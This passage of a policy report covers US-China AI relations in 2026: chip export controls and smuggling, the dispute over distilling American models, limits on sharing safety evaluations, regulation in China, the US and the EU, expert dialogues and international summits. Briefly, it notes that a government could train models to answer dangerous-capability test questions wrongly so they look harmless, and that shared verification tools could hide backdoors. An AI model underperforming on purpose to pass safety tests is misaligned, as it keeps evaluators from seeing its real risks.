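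Chinese buyers have gotten around the chip rules, some by using smugglers and shell companies and others by training their models in Southeast Asian data centers, Asia Times reports. American investigators suspect Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

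Prices suggest that smuggling meets only part of the demand. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, but Chinese companies have nothing as good for training models.

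### Looser, then tighter

The controls have expanded since 2022, but not steadily. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and the trained parameters of some models. In May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

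In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. A rule published the next month replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. Applicants must show, among other things, that the exports will not delay orders from American customers (Federal Register, 2026).

From December 2025 through May 2026, the Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 AI chips to Chinese companies, out of more than 3.4 million that sellers had asked to ship. The figures come from a congressional committee and appear in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on a Pentagon list of alleged Chinese military companies, account for 272,000 of the approved chips, or 31 percent.

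The bureau announced tighter export controls on November 16, 2026, the day Trump left for Asia. The new rule took effect on November 19, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they are barred from buying. Representative Michael Lawler had told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports did not cover cloud access, according to Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

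Under the new rule, a seller needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, or about 760 H200s. An operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading the work over several linked data centers. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule exempts computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

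Sellers now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American or has an American parent company. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick determined that these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, according to Johnson (2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The bureau also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. Days earlier, Malaysia had said that it would not let anyone use the country to get around export controls. A worldwide limit on training would need help from countries like Malaysia that Washington has now classed as smuggling risks.

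### Why licensed chips were not moving

Few of the H200 chips that Washington licensed had reached mainland China by autumn 2026, mainly because Beijing would not let them in. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). In August, Beijing began to admit some chips case by case, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). That meant Hong Kong, which lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

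Chinese customs was still blocking the licensed chips on September 19, days before Xi's visit to Washington, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). By early November, about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong, people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by AsiaOne. Most of them must have arrived after Kessler's testimony. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s.

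Beijing is reluctant to depend on American chips. Chinese officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models but should prefer Chinese processors for running them. Total approvals might stay below 200,000. The companies want far more, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over 3 million units of a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

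### The dispute over distillation

A company short of chips can save computing power by learning from someone else's model. In distillation, developers send a strong model many questions, record its answers and train their own model to give similar ones. Their model gains some of the same abilities without the costly experiments that produced them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make cheaper versions of their own models. American companies and officials object to Chinese firms distilling American models on a huge scale without permission.

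In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to carry out over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, violating its terms of service and regional restrictions. These figures come from a competitor of the three companies and don't show how much the exchanges improved their models.

The White House made a bigger accusation with less evidence. In July Michael Kratsios, its science and technology adviser, said that Moonshot had targeted Claude Fable 5 and had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on Fable 5's answers, according to *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026). Fable 5 had come out only weeks before Kimi K3, and researchers disagreed about whether Moonshot could have used it in time. In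 September several American agencies issued a joint advisory accusing Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026).

China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson said that distillation is a neutral technique companies everywhere use and that some American firms had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The spokesperson accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it used the accusations as a pretext to act against Chinese companies.

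The Chinese reply is fair about the technique, but the ministry did not address the fake accounts that Anthropic says the three firms used to get around its access rules. Chinese developers, by contrast, offer their open models to everyone, including American companies. The American case is weaker on the importance of copying, since neither Anthropic's figures nor the White House's accusation shows how much of the Chinese models' ability came from it.

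If copying American models accounts for much of China's progress in AI, an American pause would slow Chinese companies too, because they would soon have nothing newer to copy. That would weaken the argument that China would race ahead during a pause. The dispute over copying also makes it harder for the two countries to test each other's models, because testers have to ask a model many questions and record its answers, as does anyone who wants to distill it.

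### Whether denial helps an agreement

Supporters of the controls mainly expect them to provide time. They reason that frontier AI needs more chips than China can make, that the controls keep out enough foreign chips to preserve an American lead, and that a country with a lead can use some of it to work on safety. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 of them that year, less than a quarter of the number that Washington later licensed for China in six months. But the estimate is old, leaves out other Chinese producers and came from an official who was defending the controls.

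The US lead may not last. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding, 2026) cites an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power. Andrew Harding, of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, opposes any sale of advanced chips that would bring that date closer.

Chinese companies have kept close to the frontier without catching up. In November 2026 a group of senators cited estimates that China trails by six to nine months, in line with Epoch AI's average. This gap is consistent with the controls having some effect, although nobody can observe how large it would have been without them. In Gan's model, an American advantage in chips also makes a pause easier to sustain.

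The argument is weakest on how the United States would use the time. The country has not used its lead to slow down, and the White House accord does not require companies to do so.

Controls could also give Washington leverage, if Beijing wants the chips and believes it can get them in return for restraint. Chinese companies clearly want them, but their government turned away most of the H200s it could have had. It may have been holding out for better chips or for chipmaking tools. Either way, an offer of more H200s would probably win little restraint from Beijing.

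Beijing also has reason to doubt that Washington would keep its side of a bargain. Senators have proposed letting Congress review chip licenses for China, which could leave a president unable to deliver chips he had promised. US policy also changes quickly. On November 20 Trump said the United States was "not allowing data centers to go into other countries", which goes well beyond the new rule, and added that he had not briefed his officials.

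A third possible benefit is that controls keep chips where someone can count them, which would help inspectors check compliance with a future treaty. The November rule requires data centers abroad to investigate who owns and controls their customers. The rule could produce good records in Malaysia or Brazil, as long as the chips stay in large, licensed data centers. It does little about smuggled chips and nothing about chips that Huawei makes for Chinese buyers. If the controls push more of China's demand toward smugglers and domestic producers, outsiders will be able to count fewer of its chips.

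### Whether denial harms an agreement

Critics argue that denying China technology makes Beijing see safety talks as another form of containment. Chinese commentary supports this argument. Asia Times cites a July article in the state newspaper Global Times, which argued that Washington no longer expects to eliminate China as a competitor and is trying to prolong its advantage. The columnist Chen Xia predicted that the September talks would produce only "toothless risk management clauses", because the United States would not compromise on access to technology.

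American policy gives this suspicion some basis. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side in the AI talks, and his department helped write the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Harding wants Washington to keep all its chip controls and to be skeptical of any AI guardrails that it cannot enforce or verify.

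Still, the controls have not stopped the two governments from talking. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in its September statement, but also said it was willing to discuss AI with the United States. About two weeks later, the two countries agreed on their dialogue and incident channel. Beijing called the November rule "economic coercion", but Xi met Trump on the day it took effect. Distrust has not prevented agreements that require little of either side. It could still prevent an agreement that requires inspections or a limit on development, neither of which either government has yet accepted.

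Better relations may also have weakened the controls. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The critics' best evidence is China's move toward self-sufficiency. Asia Times describes a Chinese consensus that more curbs will only push Chinese companies to build their own chips and software. Beijing held back most of the H200 chips even though Chinese companies wanted them, which fits this view. James reports that Chinese-made chips are now taking over the domestic market.

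But the same evidence counts against relaxing the controls. Beijing kept pursuing self-sufficiency after Washington offered to sell it chips, so more sales might not change its course. China would probably have wanted its own chip industry even without American controls, but the controls made that goal more urgent, and lifting them would not remove the fear that Washington could impose them again.

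### Whether controls have been part of the bargaining

There is no public sign that Washington has offered to relax export controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety. Trump and Xi discussed AI safety in Beijing in May 2026, but the US trade representative said afterward that chip controls had not come up, according to Stan. The chip dispute was still unresolved at Shenzhen. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Washington's permission to sell the H200 chip comes closest to a concession, but it followed trade negotiations.

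The Commerce Department describes its licensing decisions as a matter of national security, although Trump's remark about Lutnick suggests that diplomacy also affects them. China's Commerce Ministry links the issues mainly by threatening to retaliate if Washington acts against Chinese AI companies. In its September statement, the ministry did not make relief from export controls a condition for the AI dialogue, but it called for talks based on "equality, mutual benefit and win-win cooperation", which leaves room to ask for relief later.

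Keeping the issues separate made the dialogue easier to start, because neither government had to settle the chip dispute first. But it leaves Washington with little to offer in exchange for Chinese restraint except restraint of its own. Washington could link the two issues by attaching safety conditions to chip licenses, such as a duty to report serious incidents or to admit inspectors where the chips run. Beijing might refuse, as it refused most of the H200s. Harding would object that China could break its promises later and still have the chips. If the estimate he cites is right, though, the offer will lose much of its value within about three years, as China's own chip supply grows.

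## What rivals can share about safety

The United States and China have not agreed to exchange chips for restraint on AI, but they could still share knowledge about how to make it safe. Each would benefit if the other's models were harder to misuse. Sharing is difficult because much safety research is dual use, meaning it can also serve harmful or competitive ends. A method that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, and a test for a dangerous ability may reveal how to produce it.

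Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorization. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. AI safety methods are harder to separate from the models they protect.

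### How safety research can help a rival

Sharing a safety method with a rival can make the rival's products better as well as safer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Developers use this method to make models refuse harmful requests, but it also makes models better at following instructions.

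Testing raises a similar problem. To learn whether a model is dangerous, evaluators have to draw out its best performance, which they call capability elicitation. Researchers found that one such technique, telling a model to "think step by step", greatly improved its results on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some reasoning models. Leaked test results could also point competitors toward research they would not otherwise have thought promising, as Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*.

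Sharing carries little risk when both sides already know the material, and much of the academic work is public. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the country whose researchers most often co-write papers with Americans, and Bucknall and colleagues find that Chinese and American researchers also write AI safety papers together. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. It is harder to decide whether to share what companies and governments have kept private.

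### Four areas of cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues consider four risks of working with a rival on safety. The work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They rate each risk for four areas of research.

| Area | Advances capabilities everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives a chance to do harm |
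|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

Research on verification does little to advance capabilities because verification mostly confirms claims a developer has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. But engineers who design checks for chips may have to reveal how the chips work. A partner could also build a flaw into the verification tools so that it can fake compliance later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

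Protocols are written procedures, such as a definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting a model's parameters from theft. They get the lowest ratings because they record what both sides already know. Politics can still distort them, since states have used international standards to favor their own companies.

Shared infrastructure ranges from testing software to data centers. A data center built for safety experiments can also train dangerous models, which explains the higher ratings. Testing software is less of a worry. Government safety institutes have already used two such platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, in a joint trial.

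The danger of sharing evaluations depends on what they test. Testers can compare how often models produce false or biased statements without revealing much, but sharing a serious test of hacking or weapons skills would reveal the expert knowledge it contains.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rivals, without ruling out the other two. Their risk ratings are judgments and leave out the benefits of cooperation. Protocols are safe to share largely because neither side learns anything new from them, whereas a government worried about a rival's model would learn far more from evaluations. The ratings date from April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that newer models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000 percent, so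 a joint test of models' hacking skills would probably deserve a higher risk rating today.

### An example: testing for biological misuse

The United States and China both have reason to exchange their procedures for testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. According to Casper and Mindermann, several developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk of biological misuse from their models, and others are close to releasing similarly capable models with open weights.

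The most detailed advice on such exchanges assumes that the parties trust each other. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, divides information into what evaluators can publish, what they should show only to trusted experts and agencies, and what they should keep almost entirely private. Canada's AI safety institute makes similar distinctions in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's industry department, ISED. Rival governments would not normally count as trusted partners, so they could safely start only with information they would be willing to publish.

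They could share the reporting format almost without risk. It would specify what question a test addresses, which model and settings the testers used, how expert any human participants were, and how uncertain the result is. Without a statement of uncertainty, one government could mistake a chance difference in scores for a dangerous advance by the other. In the Canadian institute's example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, but its likely score on similar questions ranges from 74 to 89 percent, so a second model that scores 87 may be no better.

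Thresholds are the levels of ability at which a developer must add safeguards or withhold a model. The two states could share them in general terms, such as "gives a person with basic training substantial help". Casper and Mindermann think even competitors may gain by cooperating on carefully defined thresholds. More detailed thresholds are riskier to share, because they can reveal which route to a weapon a government fears most. The Forum would show complete descriptions of such threats only to trusted contacts, and keep the most serious ones mostly private. A threshold set as a test score would also mean little unless both states used the same questions, since 70 percent on an easy American test might indicate less ability than 50 percent on a hard Chinese one.

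The test questions are the most dangerous part to share. Some come with answers that explain how to make a weapon. The questions also become less useful if developers train models on them, because a model can then answer from memory. A government that wanted its models to look harmless could also use the questions to train them to answer wrongly. The Canadian institute recommends describing how experts wrote and checked the questions, perhaps with invented examples, while withholding the real ones. The Forum would publish one sample question, with details such as the name of a virus removed.

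One state may be able to test a rival's model without revealing its secret test questions. Bucknall and colleagues cite early prototypes of secure computing environments that keep test data private, though both states would have to trust the equipment.

The elicitation instructions are harder to classify. A tester who lacks them may underestimate a model's capabilities, but someone planning an attack could also use them. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted to publish them, but the group didn't agree enough, so the Forum shares them only within trusted networks. Two rivals might begin by disclosing how many hours they spent on elicitation, which would at least show how much effort each had made.

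Whether to share test results depends on what they show and on timing. If a model lacks the dangerous ability being tested, evaluators can safely give a fairly full account. If it has crossed a threshold, the Forum suggests that they may publish little more than the overall level of risk. If a test exposes a specific weakness, the developer should have time to fix it before others learn of it. Thurnherr advises Britain and the United States against sharing results from unreleased models by default, even with a network of friendly institutes, because companies might stop cooperating and a leak could help competitors.

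Under these rules, if a government gives details whenever a test is reassuring, a rival can infer from a sudden lack of detail that a model has probably crossed a threshold. That would warn the rival, but it would also show its spies which model to steal.

An exchange of test results would benefit China more than the United States, because Americans can already download China's open-weight models and test them without permission. Chinese testers need access to closed American models, and the distillation dispute has made that access harder to get. The exception would be where Chinese companies had kept their best models private.

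### What "safety" means in Beijing, Washington and Brussels

Shared tests would be easier to agree on if the three main rule-makers asked the same things of developers. Their rules overlap on severe risks but differ in legal force and in how they define a safety problem.

China regulates AI through many narrow rules. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* calls this a "small-incision" approach and lists 2026 measures on AI agents, companion services and the labeling of AI-generated content. Companies must also file details of public-facing services with the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), they must disclose how they manage risk, protect data, provide human oversight, test for accuracy and cybersecurity, and moderate content. The State Administration for Market Regulation's national standard, *Basic Safety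 Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

Beijing has been slower to turn its concern about catastrophic risks into requirements. In September 2025, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds that this version discusses catastrophic risks and open models in more depth than the first, and China Briefing reports that it adds loss of control over AI to the risks covered. But the framework is guidance, and Carnegie describes an effort to improve frontier safety through better testing, without heavy regulation.

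That guidance may be turning into standards. TC260 formed a working group on AI safety standards in March 2026 (Trivium China, *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards*, 2026). Two months later, the group discussed 16 proposed national standards at a meeting with representatives of more than 200 organizations (Trivium China, *China holds major AI safety standards meeting*, 2026).

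The American federal government mostly relies on voluntary measures, such as the June 2026 order on early access to models and the White House accord. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted advice on running automated tests. But a 2025 California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents.

Developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories agree to assess risks from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The code also requires evaluators to show that their methods are sound, that their results apply outside the laboratory, and that others can reproduce those results.

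The United States, China and the EU each have some procedure for examining a powerful model before the public can use it, though the American federal one is optional. Chinese and European documents both name loss of control as a risk. A Chinese statement collected in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) calls for humans to keep the ability to "press the stop button at critical moments". Casper and Mindermann also find relevant guidance in all three places for ten principles on managing AI agents, such as giving an agent only the access it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

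Political content is the clearest difference. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Chinese regulators apply it to the stability of the state as well as to accidents. China's national standard lists content that violates "core socialist values" as a risk. Chambers describes required controls on sensitive material and mechanisms to promote "positive energy", the Communist Party's term for uplifting content. The US government also has political requirements, but the order against "woke AI" that Trump signed in July 2025 applies to models the federal government buys, not to what the public may use.

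A model that refuses to discuss a banned political subject could pass a Chinese safety review and fail an American test of neutrality, so the two countries could not simply accept each other's safety certificates. They could still accept results from individual tests. An American agency, for example, might rely on a Chinese result about biological misuse and ignore the rest of the review.

### Scientists' and think-tank dialogues

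Experts from rival countries met throughout the period when their governments barely discussed AI. Diplomats call such meetings track II dialogues. The participants are scholars, former officials and retired officers, who cannot make commitments on behalf of a government.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together some of the field's best-known scientists. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing started them in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. In Beijing in March 2024, participants called for red lines that AI development should not cross (*Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). In Venice that September, they asked states to support safety institutes, emergency preparations and research on verification (IDAIS, *Consensus Statement on AI Safety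 as a Global Public Good*, 2024). They returned to red lines in Shanghai in July 2025.

The fifth meeting, in London in 2026, was about misuse. Participants warned that people with minimal technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and that biological risks would follow soon after. They urged governments to coordinate prevention, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

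No government is publicly known to have adopted an IDAIS statement as policy. China launched a safety body five months after the Venice meeting, but it had another motive, since other countries had already formed a network of institutes without it. The scientists' influence may be more personal. *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who signed the Shanghai statement, also discussed AI safety in private meetings in China.

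The Singapore Consensus involves more companies and officials. Singapore's government held the meetings behind it in April 2025 and May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition, including staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. Others came from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and a Chinese government research academy, but nobody came from an American federal agency. All contributors took part as individuals.

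They agreed on priorities for research on assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems in use, and preparing society for failures. Several would matter to a future agreement, including shared incident reporting and hardware that lets a state prove it is keeping a commitment without exposing secrets. But Casper and Mindermann describe the document as a scientific consensus on research, and it leaves out policy research. Companies could endorse all of it without delaying a product. Singapore is the only government that has clearly acted, by organizing the process and giving it attention, and no state has taken on an obligation.

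The International AI Safety Report has the strongest official backing. China and the United States both took part in the 2024 interim edition. Although governments commissioned the report, Bengio and colleagues point out that its experts control the contents. They review evidence and leave policy to others, which makes agreement easier but gives governments nothing specific to carry out. The report's main effect has been to supply common evidence. Xiao Qian, a deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, uses its findings on cyberattacks and biology to argue for cooperation with Washington. The UN has since created its own scientific panel.

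Xiao's center and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, run the longest of these dialogues, with 14 rounds held since October 2019. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* that the two sides have issued three reports on AI terms. A glossary is a modest result, but it is useful when one side's word for safety also covers censorship.

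Xiao has proposed better communication about major AI incidents and joint discussions of safety testing. When the two governments agreed on their incident channel that September, they also promised to exchange testing practices. The agreement closely matches Xiao's proposals, but this does not prove that they influenced it, because Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to start official talks. Sun Chenghao, another researcher at the center, makes the more limited claim that track II keeps communication going and builds an expert consensus that official talks can later use.

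### The network of institutes and China's position

Government testers have a separate forum. In November 2024 ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. The members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. Britain became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

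The new name describes a narrower mandate. Members now work on measuring what advanced models can do, which they present as a way to help businesses and governments adopt AI with confidence. The network does not license models or set limits on them. The American member, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of NIST, which promises to use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for sound measurement (NIST, 2026).

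Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science had completed their first guide to good practice by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), explains how to choose a test, bring out a model's abilities and check an automated grader against human judgment. It excludes tests of AI agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task, and it gives no advice on interpreting results. Two governments comparing biological risks would find help with the simplest tests but little on the studies that matter most.

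China has never belonged to the network. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) during the Paris summit in February 2025 and describe it as China's counterpart to the foreign institutes. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets it as a bid to be included in international discussions. CnAISDA is itself a network, whose founders include Tsinghua, Peking University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the state research academy that is also among the Singapore contributors. It claims to represent China abroad, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes obstacles to it gaining real influence.

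In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai on frontier testing and on whether countries could recognize each other's standards. More than 70 people attended, including members of conference delegations from the United States, Britain, Singapore and South Korea, all of which belong to the network. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure* (2026) mentions no agreement from the meeting.

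The case for keeping China out of the network is about protecting confidential information. The Canadian institute lists the network's members among the parties that could receive methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and some members might stop sharing such methods if a Chinese body were present. Thurnherr points out that every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. This argument does not apply to the network's public work, such as the guide to automated testing, which anyone in Beijing can already read. Members would risk little by inviting Chinese experts to help write the next guide if they kept sensitive findings for separate meetings. They would find it harder to judge whether CnAISDA could get Chinese developers to use the guide.

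## Summits and United Nations bodies open to every state

All 193 member states of the United Nations can attend its AI meetings, and Barbados has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. The network of AI testing institutes, by contrast, began with ten members and still does not include China.

### The case for including everyone

The argument for making AI rules at the UN has three premises:

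1. People exposed to a serious risk should have a say in how governments manage it.
2. Governments tend not to follow rules that they had no part in making.
3. Only the UN includes every country.

If all three are true, the UN should make global rules on AI, or at least approve them. Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2025) make a similar case in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, arguing that no single country or region can effectively constrain a technology whose risks cross borders, and that no country can escape those risks. Their group worked under the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, and most contributors came from Chinese companies and universities.

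Few people would reject outright the premise that countries affected by AI should have a say in governing it. Poor countries have almost no part in building frontier models but are poorly equipped to respond when someone misuses one. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, cites World Bank figures of 500 incident response teams in high-income countries and six in low-income ones, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But a say can mean anything from a chance to comment to a veto, so the premise doesn't show that every government should have an equal vote.

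Only some rules need wide consent to work. Foreign companies follow EU product rules because they want to sell in Europe, even though their own governments had no vote on those rules. Wide consent matters more for a rule that many countries must enforce, such as a ceiling on training compute, but even that would depend far more on the United States and China than on the other 191 UN members.

Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, is an exception to the third premise because it has no seat at the UN. Still, no other political body comes closer to including everyone.

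Critics object that the UN is slow, that its texts contain only what no state objects to, and that it has no power over the few states that matter most. General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States and China can each veto them. Negotiators in the Assembly usually seek consensus, which lets any determined government weaken a text. They can vote instead, but the losing side may then ignore the result.

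### Four summits, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The AI summits that began in 2023 are held outside the UN, and each host decides whom to invite and what to discuss. The number of governments supporting the summits' main texts roughly tripled in little more than two years, which makes the summits a useful test of the argument.

| Summit | Governments that endorsed the main text | Notable absences |
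|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, in the ministers' statement | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60, including China and India | United States, Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80, including the United States, China and Britain | None of the leading AI powers |

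At Bletchley, governments focused on frontier AI and recognized a need to work together on its risks, in a declaration reproduced in Digital Watch's *The Bletchley declaration on AI safety*. They promised to identify shared dangers and base their own policies on them, but none accepted a test or a limit. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and leading companies, which did not include China, agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Britain and the United States set up safety institutes. An interim edition of the scientific report that governments commissioned at the summit appeared six months later.

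In Seoul, ministers promised to work out the thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. China took part in the ministers' session but did not sign. Sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, made a firmer promise to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own limits. About a dozen companies had published frameworks by the spring of 2025. But the United Nations panel noted in July 2026 that developers still define their own thresholds, without standard tests or outside verification.

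France hosted the Paris summit with India and widened the agenda to jobs, culture, energy use and AI in the public interest. The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President Vance objected to heavy regulation and warned other governments against working with authoritarian ones. British officials said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity. Its most tangible result was Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects that started with $400 million. Governments did not agree on the thresholds that ministers had promised to work on in Seoul.

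India, the first developing country to host, called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and focused on access. Governments endorsed a declaration about spreading AI's benefits through voluntary projects, and several leading companies promised to test their models in more languages. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit "We totally reject global governance of AI", according to SpaceDaily's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). He urged other countries to build their own "sovereign" AI on American technology, New India Abroad reports. The United States later signed the declaration, which did not conflict with Kratsios's position because it imposed no obligations.

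### Whether safety lost ground

Judging by the summit texts, governments shifted their focus from the catastrophic risks of frontier models at Bletchley to risk thresholds in Seoul, then to inclusion and sustainability in Paris and the spread of AI in New Delhi. The name of the event also changed, from "safety" to "action" to "impact".

As membership widened, developing countries' interests probably pulled the summits toward capacity building. A host who wants 80 signatures needs a text that offers something to 80 governments, and governments as a group put capacity building first in their submissions to the UN.

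However, the newcomers did not block any safety measure that the original members had agreed on. China dropped out in Seoul, when the group was still small and focused on frontier risk. The two refusals in Paris came from founders of the series, and the American one followed a change of government three weeks earlier. The United States had helped build the network of safety institutes under Biden, but under Trump it opposed anything that resembled international regulation. A summit limited to the original 28 countries would have met the same resistance.

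The larger meetings stopped focusing on safety, but experts and a smaller group of governments continued the technical work outside the main declarations, through the testing network and the Bengio report. Critics of universal membership recommend roughly this division, though it leaves most countries out of the technical work.

### From two resolutions to a panel

The UN has had both AI safety and access to AI on its agenda from the start. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution, drafted by the United States, on safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. It called on states not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. In July the Assembly adopted a resolution drafted by China on AI capacity building. It called for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that China can cite against export controls. The two resolutions,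 which do not cover military AI, passed without a vote, and each country supported the other's.

That September, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of non-binding commitments on technology that included creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Spain and Costa Rica then led another eleven months of talks on how the two bodies would work.

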